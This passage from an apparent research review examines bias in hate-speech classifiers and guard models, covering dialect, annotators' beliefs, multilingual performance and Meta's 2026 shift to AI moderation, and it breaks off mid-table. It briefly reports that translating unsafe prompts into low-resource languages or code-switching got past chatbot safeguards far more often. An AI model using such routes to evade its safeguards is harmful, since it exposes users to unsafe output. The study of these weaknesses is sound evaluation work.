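The main weakness is that no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. GPT-5.4 sometimes added slang as well as changing the grammar. A harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard doing a "dynamic jump trick" became one about a boy "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and its NSFW-T score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Back-translation by another model suggested the prompts kept their meaning, but part of the measured effect may come from GPT-5.4's stereotype of how people talk.

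Chatbots can also protect too little. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two open chat models refused fewer requests when the instructions were in African American or Singaporean English.

### Annotators' beliefs

If annotators misread a dialect, an obvious remedy is to recruit a more varied group. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested which differences between annotators affect their ratings. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then to answer questions about their politics and beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swearing.

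For the anti-Black posts, beliefs predicted the ratings much better than race did. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), as did those who believed more strongly in unrestricted speech (−0.47) and those who were more politically conservative (−0.44). Participants who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate the posts as more racist (+0.53). Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they thought the posts were.

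The strongest of these correlations results partly from the test's design. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that statement will naturally not rate it as racist.

More conservative annotators, and those with higher scores for racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Such annotators add both kinds of error to a training set, labelling attacks on Black people harmless and harmless posts in the dialect offensive. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs.

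In a second study that more closely resembled ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Ratings of anti-Black posts were still linked to annotators' beliefs about race and hate speech, but less clearly. The links in both studies are correlations, and the annotators gave their own opinions without a written definition.

Choosing experts instead of crowdworkers to label the data does not reliably solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which both groups showed similar biases. In Davidson's comparison, feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled the Waseem dataset, but the classifier trained on their labels still marked tweets in African American English as sexist twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

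### Values in different countries

Most of this research is about Americans. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) asked whether people from different parts of the world also judge safety differently, after allowing for age, gender and ethnicity. They searched 1,062 papers and found only eight datasets with enough information about the annotators to test this. The texts and images in these datasets range from hate speech to chatbot conversations.

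They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Then they fitted a statistical model to each dataset to predict a person's rating of an item:

rating = average + demographics + cultural zone + individual rater + item + error

Adding the cultural zone significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, but across those six it explained on average only about 6% of the remaining variation between raters. Two people from the same zone can still disagree a great deal, so recruiting by country captures only a little of the variety in people's judgements.

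Small average differences can still matter for particular items. For this part of the study, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups according to whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression more. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. A pool of annotators without that group would label the item safe. Between 11% and 14% of items were culturally sensitive in the four largest datasets they could use, compared with 3% in a dataset about the severity of different harms.

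Some of these items probably count as culturally sensitive only by chance. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups would call a post unsafe, and five people from each group rate it. By the paper's formula, the post would count as culturally sensitive 27% of the time. This is less likely with more raters or clearer posts, and many of the real items had more raters. With a stricter cut-off, the overall rate drops to about 3%, which is a safer estimate of how much a narrow pool of raters would miss.

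Language models could not replace the missing annotators. Four models predicted each group's verdict, but on the one dataset with all four groups they didn't consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe". In another experiment, Saakyan and colleagues trained models to separate items that everyone considered safe from items that everyone considered unsafe. This training did not transfer to culturally sensitive items, but training on sensitive items did help with the clear ones. A dataset limited to cases that everyone agrees on may therefore leave out the most useful training examples.

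### Keep the disagreement or write a stricter rule?

Most datasets combine several judgements into one label by majority vote. This can erase a minority's view even when the pool is varied. Suppose 80% of Black annotators and 30% of other annotators would call a certain post offensive, and 15% of the pool is Black. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators would then call the post offensive only about 28% of the time, compared with about 94% for five Black annotators.

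Saakyan and colleagues treat such disagreement as information, and Sap and colleagues recommend looking beyond a single combined label. If a dataset records both the 80% and the 30%, an operator can see that the post offends the people it is about. The single label "harmless" hides this, and a classifier trained on it learns the majority's view as fact.

The case for one strict written standard is that annotators should apply a policy, not report their feelings. Asking people how offensive they find a post invites them to use their politics, and Sap and colleagues asked this way deliberately because they wanted to study opinions. A platform that removes a post needs to be able to explain why to its author, and "34% of our annotators disliked it" is a poor explanation. Without a written rule, there is also no basis for saying that an annotator who marks every tweet in African American English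 as offensive is wrong, because the labels are only opinions.

A written definition can help annotators agree. In HateCheck, ten trained annotators who were given one reached 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though Röttger and colleagues had deliberately written clear-cut sentences, which made high agreement likely.

Written instructions worked less well on real tweets. The crowdworkers who labelled Davidson's dataset were told to judge the whole tweet in context and not to treat a word as hateful in itself, however offensive it was. The classifier trained on their labels still had the largest racial gap of the five. The instructions may have helped with the most serious label, hate speech. Among tweets with the n-word ending in "-a", this classifier labelled fewer of the African American English ones as hate speech, but more of them as offensive. Telling annotators to consider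 context is of limited use if they see only the tweet and don't know the dialect.

The two approaches are partly compatible. A team can write a rule, have a varied group apply it, and keep the individual votes. Disagreement then shows where the rule is unclear or where some annotators lack knowledge that others have. If speakers of a dialect say a phrase is a greeting, that is a fact about the language, and other annotators' votes shouldn't count against it.

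### Whose standard should decide

Other disagreements are about values, and a more varied pool can't settle those. In the invented example, if half the pool is Black instead of 15%, five random annotators will label the post offensive about 59% of the time. The label depends on who the team recruited, and the team can't tell from the data which mix is right. The pool could match the platform's users, the country's population, the community where the post appeared, or the people the post is about.

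Letting the people discussed in a post decide whether it is harmful is an attractive rule for attacks on Black people, because they bear the harm. The rule is harder to apply to Saakyan and colleagues' two examples of culturally sensitive items. One is an angry comment about how many decades the Catholic Church will need to "wise up". All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values called it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The other praises Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of the 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, compared with one of the five from secular countries that put more weight on survival.

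The paper counts both as cases that a narrow pool of annotators could wrongly label safe. That makes sense if any group's objection is enough to make a comment unsafe. But under that rule, a platform would remove criticism of the Church because some religious people found it offensive, and the study doesn't count such wrongful removals.

HateCheck's definition, which covers only attacks on protected groups, would probably include the comment about Uganda and exclude the one about the Church. But Röttger and colleagues based their list of protected groups mainly on British, American and European Union law, so this standard also comes from particular places, and whoever chooses it has to defend that choice to people who don't share it.

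The right label for a reclaimed slur can depend on who is speaking. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user directs the n-word ending in "-a" at a Black user. If only Black users may use the word, identical posts from a Black user and a white user need different labels, and a classifier that reads only the text will get one of them wrong. Hartmann and colleagues recommend research on giving classifiers more context, including information about the sender. To enforce this rule, the platform would have to record or guess each user's race, and many of the people it was trying to protect might object to that more than to an occasional wrongful removal.

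## Languages and countries

African American English is a variety of English, the language for which safety classifiers have the most training data. Most other languages have far less, even though developers now list more of them as supported. PolyGuard's developers list 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's list 119. Meta (2026) announced in March that its newest moderation systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

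A classifier's list of supported languages usually means only that the training data contained some text in each language. That text may be translated from English, use a different script from the one people type in, or come from a different country from the users.

### What a list of languages leaves out

Sabadin and colleagues note that guard models with wide language coverage rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data. Translating the data adds a language without adding new kinds of harm, as PolyGuard's corpus showed. The translated text also reads like a translation program's output rather than like people's posts. If developers also test the model on translated text, the test has the same weakness as the training data and won't reveal it.

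HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than fifty languages, is an extreme case. Its creators translated it semi-automatically from an Italian list. When Sabadin's team ran it on harmless test sentences that resemble hate speech, it matched a word in 53% of the English sentences but only 4% of the Arabic ones. Arabic often attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the next word, so exact matching may have missed some listed terms.

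Script causes a similar problem. The standard script for Hindi is Devanagari, but people often type informal Hindi in Latin letters, as in "Yeh film bilkul bakwas thi" ("This film was complete rubbish"). The two spellings of a word share no characters, so HurtLex, which has its Hindi entries in Devanagari, matched nothing in romanised Hindi. A language model can learn both forms only if its training text includes both, and machine translation from English into Hindi would normally produce Devanagari.

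People who speak several languages also code-switch, meaning they change language within a conversation or a sentence ("Yaar, that movie was total bakwas"). An operator that sends each post to a classifier for its main language would treat this sentence as English, and the English classifier might miss the one rude word, "bakwas". In 2018, Bohra and colleagues released a dataset of mixed Hindi-English hate speech that they believed was the first of its kind. According to Sabadin and colleagues, such datasets are still scarce and most safety tests contain no mixed-language text. They also cite a 2024 study by Yoo, Yang and Lee, in which code-switched requests drew unsafe answers from chatbots more often than English requests did.

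Training data in the right language and script can still come from the wrong country. A model trained on American hate speech was almost useless on Nigerian tweets, and in HateDay the best detector's score varied widely among countries where people tweet mainly in English. The people who label posts may also work in a different country from the people who write them. Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, cite a Facebook policy manager who disclosed that most reviewers of Mandarin posts were based in Singapore, although many of the posts came from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

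### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems distinguish hate from harmless text that resembles it. They used sentences from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, which native-speaking experts wrote or checked. The hateful sentences, about 140 per language, were all implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. The harmless sentences mentioned a group, quoted hate to oppose it, negated a hateful statement or contained ordinary swearing. The English set also included reclaimed slurs.

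The systems were HurtLex, PolyGuard, two sizes of Qwen3Guard (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and a toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages. The team used AUC to measure how well each system ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones.

The standard was the performance of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences for the original test suites. Because they answered yes or no, the team used their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that they labelled correctly. For yes-or-no answers, this equals the AUC. HurtLex doesn't give scores either, so its column also shows balanced accuracy. A value of 0.5 in any column means performance at chance level.

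| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | HurtLex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
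| Hindi (romanised) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system performed reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the native speakers' standard was low because the annotators had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, a borderline case. The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck excludes sentences that annotators disagreed about. Without English, the systems still performed reliably worse in 46 of 50 pairings.

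The larger Qwen3Guard had a mean AUC of 0.81 in nine languages, compared with 0.65 for the smaller one. In Arabic the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi both models scored 0.54. PolyGuard shows the same pattern, although its developers list both Arabic and Hindi as training languages.

The toxicity classifier is an even stronger reason to distrust such lists. Its documentation lists eight of the eleven languages, omitting Dutch, Polish and Portuguese. Its average AUC is 0.57 in the listed languages and 0.61 in the other three. The difference is small and the sentences vary by language, but there is no sign that the classifier performs better in the listed languages.

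At each system's usual setting, an AUC near 0.5 looks like this, in per cent of sentences flagged:

| System | English: harmless | English: hateful | Arabic: harmless | Arabic: hateful | Romanised Hindi: harmless | Romanised Hindi: hateful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity classifier | 52 | 58 | 44 | 48 | 58 | 81 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41 | 85 | 43 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26 | 91 | 29 | 37 | 20 | 23 |
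| PolyGuard | 61 | 99 | 69 | 84 | 57 | 60 |

The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless sentences in romanised Hindi and 23% of the hateful ones, so its flags barely distinguish the two. The weaker toxicity classifier did best of the five in romanised Hindi, so the text is not impossible for software to classify. Sabadin's team did not test the same sentences in Devanagari, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the guard models' poor performance is due to the script. Script is unlikely to explain the poor results in Arabic.

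A single threshold for all languages also produces different error rates in each. The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the implicit hate and flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French. In Portuguese, it missed 25% and flagged 58%. Setting a separate threshold for each language would even out these errors but not reduce them much, because in both languages the classifier ranks implicit hate above harmless sentences only slightly more often than chance.

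Sabadin's team used the guard models for a task they weren't designed for. Their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but the team gave them isolated sentences as if users had typed them to an assistant. A guard model might reasonably flag a prompt that quotes hate speech, even when the writer is condemning it. That could explain some of the over-flagging in every language, but not why the models can barely distinguish the two kinds of sentence in Arabic when they do so fairly well in Dutch.

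The team also has a commercial interest. Sabadin runs Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Harding co-founded the company and Kingston advises it. They argue that classifiers should recognise what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than the words it uses. Their experiment supports only their criticism of existing systems and, as they acknowledge, doesn't test whether the kind they favour would do better. The test sentences and models are public, so others can check the figures.

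### The gap that chance produces

One summary of results like these is the worst-served language's error rate minus the best-served language's. Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting this gap, but warn that it will be above zero even if a system serves every language equally well.

Suppose a system's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and a team tests it on 100 sentences per language. Sampling error alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of

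√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

Some languages will come out at 7% and others at 14%. With ten languages and 100 sentences per language, the highest and lowest results are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, or about 9 points. Sabadin's simulations give 9.2. The gap falls to 4.6 points with 400 sentences per language, and rises to 11.1 with twenty languages at 100 sentences each. In each case, a ranking would put some language last, but a second test would probably put a different one there.

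An ordinary confidence interval can make chance differences between languages look like a real gap. Sabadin's team simulated ten equally served languages and used the usual method of resampling the data (the bootstrap) to estimate the gap between the highest and lowest results. The intervals never included the true gap of zero, because a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative. The team recommends shuffling the results among the languages many times and recording the gap each time, which shows how large a gap to expect if language made no difference.

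Test suites built from templates need more care because sentences from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Each language in the experiment had only about 20 templates for implicit hate. Shuffling whole templates made the expected gap about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent sentences.

The gaps in missed hate exceed what chance would produce. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the implicit hate in English and 77% in romanised Hindi, a gap of 69 points, compared with about 24 expected by chance. With Hindi excluded, the gap between English and Arabic was still 55 points, compared with 20 expected by chance.

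PolyGuard clearly protects Arabic speakers less than speakers of the nine better-served languages, but the evidence that it wrongly flags them more often is weak. Sabadin and colleagues report that PolyGuard over-flags Arabic more than any other language, and misses more hate in Arabic than in any other language except romanised Hindi. However, its largest gap in over-flagging is 12.3 points, slightly below the 12.6 points that their own shuffling test gives for a classifier that serves all languages equally.

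### Test sets built by native speakers

None of the eleven languages is low-resource (having very little digital text), so the experiment probably understates how much classifiers' performance varies between languages. Results for chatbots suggest how large the differences could be. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate in getting past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. That model is now old, and refusing a request is a different task from classifying a post, though both depend on recognising harm in the language.

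*AfriHate* (Muhammad and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of datasets of hateful and abusive language in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the regional culture. Muhammad and colleagues found that models' performance varied greatly by language. They also describe documented cases in the Global South where platforms did not moderate at all or removed posts because of a keyword taken out of context.

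*SEAHateCheck* (Ng and colleagues, 2026) applies HateCheck's functional testing method to low-resource languages of Southeast Asia. Models were least accurate in Tagalog and remained weak on implicit hate. They also struggled with implicit hate in the eleven-language test, so the problem is probably not specific to that test's sentences.

As in any cross-dataset test, a model may score lower in one of these languages just because the posts are harder. Comparing each score with native speakers' accuracy on the same posts, as Sabadin's team did, accounts for this and also exposes unreliable labels. The French sentences came from native-speaking experts, yet other native speakers rejected more than half of the supposedly harmless ones. An operator who relied on the labels alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about French.

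### Facebook before its language models

Facebook has had trouble moderating across languages for years, with severe consequences. An assessment the company commissioned concluded that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's moderation had failed to detect and deal with posts attacking Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Sabadin and colleagues mention both cases. Staffing and company policy also contribute to such failures, so these cases are not direct evidence about training data.

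Lien and Vishwanath collect some older figures on the software. In 2019 Facebook had hate-speech classifiers for more than 40 languages, but they covered only 4 of India's 22 official ones. According to an internal document, Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic were wrong 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. That is presumably a share of the posts they flagged, not of all posts, which would mean a precision of 23%. Such low precision is bad for the people affected, but because terrorist content is so rare, even a low false positive rate could produce it.

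Leaked documents also revealed that Facebook ran some posts through Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could judge them. Lien and Vishwanath tested this practice in a survey experiment published in 2025. They took four Mandarin posts and their English translations from a leaked document. One post meant "You go die", and the translation was "Monkey". They showed the translations to people in the United States and the originals to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, and asked both groups whether each post broke a platform's rules. After dropping people who objected to two or more of five harmless posts, they had 175 English answers and 88 Mandarin ones. The two groups' judgements differed significantly.

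The experiment tests human reviewers, not a classifier, and uses only four posts. The two groups also lived in different countries and may have had different ideas about what a platform should allow. Lien and Vishwanath had accurate English versions of all four posts but didn't show them to anyone. Showing them to a third group, made up of Americans, would have separated the effect of bad translation from that of nationality. Still, no reviewer could have recognised the death wish that was translated as "Monkey".

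According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the language models that now moderate Meta's platforms were trained partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions. If some of those reviewers worked from poor translations or did not know the country involved, their mistakes became training labels.

### Meta's change in 2026

Meta moved to language models in stages. WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, quoted a May 2025 report in which Meta described language models as "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on moderators employed by contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In June the *Financial Times* reported that language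 models had already replaced about half of human review requests.

Summaries of that report disagree about the year of the replacement. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. A Chinese summary from 25 June, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), cites people familiar with the matter as saying it happened "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is almost certainly right, because it fits Meta's own statements much better. In March the company was still "experimenting" with the new systems, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes it as beginning to deploy systems it had previously been testing.

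The summaries also differ on Meta's plans. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that the AI share of all review tasks will rise to 90% by the end of 2026. The other three limit the 90% to certain types of content. All four use the figure for work that people used to do. Automated systems were already making many decisions before any person saw the post.

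Meta's evidence for the new systems is a set of test results. The company says they make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" on average and find 10% more actual violations. In its March announcement, it said the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. None of these results is for hate speech, and none is broken down by language.

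Employees give a less favourable account. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a November *Guardian* report in which staff said the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should have stayed up. Some moderation teams had lost half their staff, and users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. These accounts are anonymous, come from people whose colleagues are losing their jobs to the software, and include no error rates. But staff who handle the mistakes are well placed to notice that mistakes are concentrated in some languages, and Sabadin's team measured the same pattern in other models.

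*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), another summary of the same report, adds a count from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Wrongful takedowns could have increased, or more people could have learned where to report them.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" can hide

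Most reviews are in a few large languages, so an average mainly reflects performance in those languages. In the invented example below, AI replaces human reviewers for 100,000 reviews, a tenth of which are in less common languages.

| | Reviews | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large languages | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 6,750 (7.5%) |
| Other languages | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,950 (19.5%) |
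| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but almost twice as many in the less common languages, so Meta's claim and its employees' complaints could both be true.

The average could equally hide an improvement. If Meta's reviewers in some language worked from machine translations, a language model that reads the original text might easily do better. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* lists better moderation in low-resource languages among the possible benefits of the change. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also wants the company to collect more data on how the systems perform and publish what it finds.

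Meta's method of testing its AI enforcement systems may be least reliable in the languages where their accuracy is most in doubt. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only when it consistently beats current methods. In a language with few experienced reviewers, or with reviewers from another country, that comparison is a weaker test of whether a decision was right.

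It is also unclear which model produced the figures. The Decoder and heise both report that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The 13% and 10% appeared in coverage of the June report, and Meta gave the same two numbers in November as the result of its "latest tests". Two models might have produced identical results, or Meta may have repeated old figures. A new model can do better on average but worse in a particular language, so each language would need retesting after the switch.

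Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 sentences per language are enough to detect most cases where the error rate in one language is 10 percentage points higher than in the rest, and about 800 are enough for a difference of 5 points. Each kind of error needs its own sample, so testing the 80 or so languages that Meta covered before 2026 with 800 harmful and 800 harmless posts in each would take 128,000 posts, roughly half as many as the HateDay researchers labelled. The hard part would be finding 800 harmful posts in the smaller languages, and people who know those languages well enough to label them.

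## Is the bias in the data or in the architecture?

Suppose a test finds that a classifier misses twice as much abuse in one language as in the others. The developer could collect more posts in that language, relabel the existing ones, train a bigger model or lower the threshold for flagging a post. The best choice depends partly on what caused the problem. Many researchers blame the data, while others put more blame on how developers design and train models. There are several possible causes besides data and architecture, although people often describe the dispute as being between those two.

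### Six possible causes

A developer can change at least six things about a classifier. (The tokeniser, in the third row, is the part that divides text into words and pieces of words.)

| Part | What the developer can change | How it could harm one group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Which posts go into the training set | The group's name appears mostly in attacks |
| Labels | Who labels the posts, and under what rules | Annotators mistake a dialect for abuse |
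| Architecture | The network's design, size and tokeniser | The tokeniser breaks one language's words into meaningless fragments |
| Training objective | Which errors training penalises, and how heavily | Errors on a rare group add too little to the penalty |
| Compression | How many of the model's weights to delete or round off | The model loses what it had learned about rare cases |
| Threshold | The score at which the system acts | Harmless posts score higher in one language than in another |

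Strictly speaking, "architecture" covers only the third row. In arguments about bias, people often use the word for everything except the text and the labels, so readers can mistake a finding about thresholds or training settings for evidence about network design.

Pretraining makes the effects of data and architecture even harder to separate. Most classifiers start from a language model that someone else has trained on general text. RoBERTa is similar in design to BERT but was pretrained on far more text, so a developer who switches from BERT to RoBERTa changes both the architecture and the data.

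Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, separate bias that is already in the data from bias that the algorithm adds. They call the first "negative legacy" and the second "underestimation". Applied to moderation, their measure would be:

underestimation score = share of a group's posts that the classifier calls harmless ÷ share that annotators called harmless

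If annotators labelled 60% of the posts in a dialect harmless and the classifier labels only 48% harmless, the score is 48/60, or 0.8, so the classifier treats the dialect worse than its annotators did. A score of 1 means the classifier matches the annotators' overall rate, even if their labels were unfair.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham tested seven kinds of model on simulated university admissions. Underestimation got worse when they added noise to the data, when successful applicants from the disadvantaged group were rare, and when they used stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting complicated patterns. Choosing training settings to reduce underestimation improved the score by only about 2%, while adding invented examples of successful disadvantaged applicants brought it close to 1. In this simulation, the most effective remedy for bias added by the algorithm was a change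 to the data, so the success of a data fix does not prove that the data caused the problem.

### The case for blaming the data

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier learns whatever patterns go with the labels in its training data.
2. If the text is narrow or the labels are wrong, some of those patterns will fail for other groups.
3. Changing the data while keeping the same network changes the errors a lot.
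4. Changing the network while keeping the same data changes them only a little.
5. Most of the bias therefore comes from the data.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third has good support. On random Nigerian tweets, the same network had an average precision of 0.6% or 22.5% depending on its training set. More varied synthetic text raised PersonaHate's scores with the network held fixed, and HateDay's correlations weakly support the same premise. Testing the fourth premise requires a different kind of experiment, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone has done it.

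In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared several ways to stop a classifier from over-flagging African American English. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on 86,000 tweets from Founta's dataset. One method changed the training objective by pairing the classifier with a simple model that used only a tweet's estimated dialect, so that the classifier would rely less on dialect. Other methods kept a third of the training tweets, chosen by how confident a model was in each tweet's label during training.

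The last method changed labels. Zhou's team had GPT-3 rewrite tweets in African American English as white-aligned English. If annotators had called the original toxic but a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, the team relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels, and the team agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

| Change | Part changed | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged |
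| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 16.8% |
| Training against dialect cues | Objective | 16.1% |
| Random third of the tweets | Text | 16.7% |
| Third with the most variable confidence | Text | 16.0% |
| Third with the lowest confidence | Text | 13.7% |
| Third with the highest confidence | Text | 19.5% |
| 954 tweets relabelled | Labels | 12.7% |

Relabelling did best, but by only one point over training on the low-confidence third. The two methods differed more on a second test, which used unlabelled tweets by people who had reported their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of Black authors' tweets and 7.2% of white authors' tweets, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Relabelling reduced the gap to 3.7 points, while training on the low-confidence third reduced it only to 5.3.

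The relabelling only changed labels from toxic to harmless, so the classifier was likely to flag fewer tweets in the dialect whether or not the new labels were right. False positive rates don't measure how much real abuse the classifier then missed.

For swearing, changing the training objective worked better than filtering the data. The original classifier flagged 64.7% of harmless tweets that contained swear words. The best data filter cut this to 60.3%, and training the classifier to rely less on those words cut it to 43.7%. That training also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%. The best remedy depended on the kind of bias. All these classifiers used the same architecture, so the experiment supports the third premise but doesn't test the fourth.

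### A Polish classifier and its 62 training settings

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, come closer to testing the fourth premise. They built a Polish-text classifier with five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Across 62 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, macro F1 on held-out data varied by less than two points. They conclude that "what the model sees matters far more than how it is optimized".

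The evidence for the effect of data comes from a different test, Gadzi Język, a set of 520 Polish prompts that mostly ask a chatbot to help with crimes. Górski's team started from the best combination of settings, which had a macro F1 of 63.3%, and changed one setting at a time. The table shows how many points each change took off that score.

| Change | Part changed | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
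| Remove all synthetic examples | Text and labels | 16.2 |
| Replace the loss function with a standard one | Objective | 12.8 |
| Retrain every layer of the network | Training setting | 5.2 |
| Remove only the synthetic examples about crime | Text and labels | 4.6 |
| Retrain none of the original layers | Training setting | 3.8 |
| Drop a rule that rewards consistent predictions | Objective | 2.0 |

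Removing the synthetic examples hurt performance most, but replacing the loss function (the formula that turns errors into a penalty) hurt it almost as much. The team had written the synthetic examples as commands because Gadzi Język's prompts are commands, so part of the examples' benefit came from matching the test.

The figure of less than two points for training settings comes from text that resembles the training data, where most reasonable settings work. Such choices can matter more on unfamiliar text. In another experiment, changing how the network combines information from the words in a text raised macro F1 on the held-out data by 0.3 points but lowered it on Gadzi Język from 69.9% to 60.6%. All these differences are imprecise because some categories are rare in Gadzi Język (only four prompts count as vulgar), and the 95% interval around 69.9% runs from 49.3% to 79.7%.

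Thresholds also had a large effect. Adjusting each category's threshold and rescaling the scores raised macro F1 on the test prompts from 49.3% to 69.9%, with no change to the network or its training data. But those settings would have flagged every harmless text as crime, because the prompts used to choose them included almost no harmless ones. Settings chosen on more balanced data flagged only 5.5% of safe text, but gave a macro F1 of 49.6% on Gadzi Język.

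Tuning one small model can't show how architectures compare. Górski and colleagues did compare four pretrained models in an early experiment, and the best, HerBERT, beat the next by 32 points, twice the effect of the synthetic data. That result is also hard to interpret, because the four models are of the same general type but were pretrained on different text, and three of them used identical training settings that may have suited HerBERT better.

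A simple model that only counts words and short strings of letters differs more clearly in design. It reached 86.8% on the held-out data, compared with 91.1% for the finished HerBERT classifier, and 46.2% on Gadzi Język, compared with 49.6%. On this task, a very different design changed the results by only a few points, which gives some support to the fourth premise.

### Which kind of bias matters most

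Elsafoury and colleagues ranked sources of bias by trying to remove each one. They trained ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw comments that mention gender, race or religion, and measured how much false positive rates, recall and AUC differed between groups.

Bias from pretraining seemed to matter least, since removing social stereotypes from the pretrained models before training mostly failed to narrow the gaps. Removing them after training narrowed many of the gaps but left the classifiers little better than guessing.

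Balancing the share of toxic comments across groups improved all three measures in only two of nine combinations of model and attribute. The most effective method was to copy comments and swap the group they named, so that each group appeared in the same sentences. It improved all three measures in seven combinations and slightly raised overall AUC.

The recall gap between religious groups shows how the data and the model interact. The figures are in percentage points.

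| Model | Original training data | With swapped comments added |
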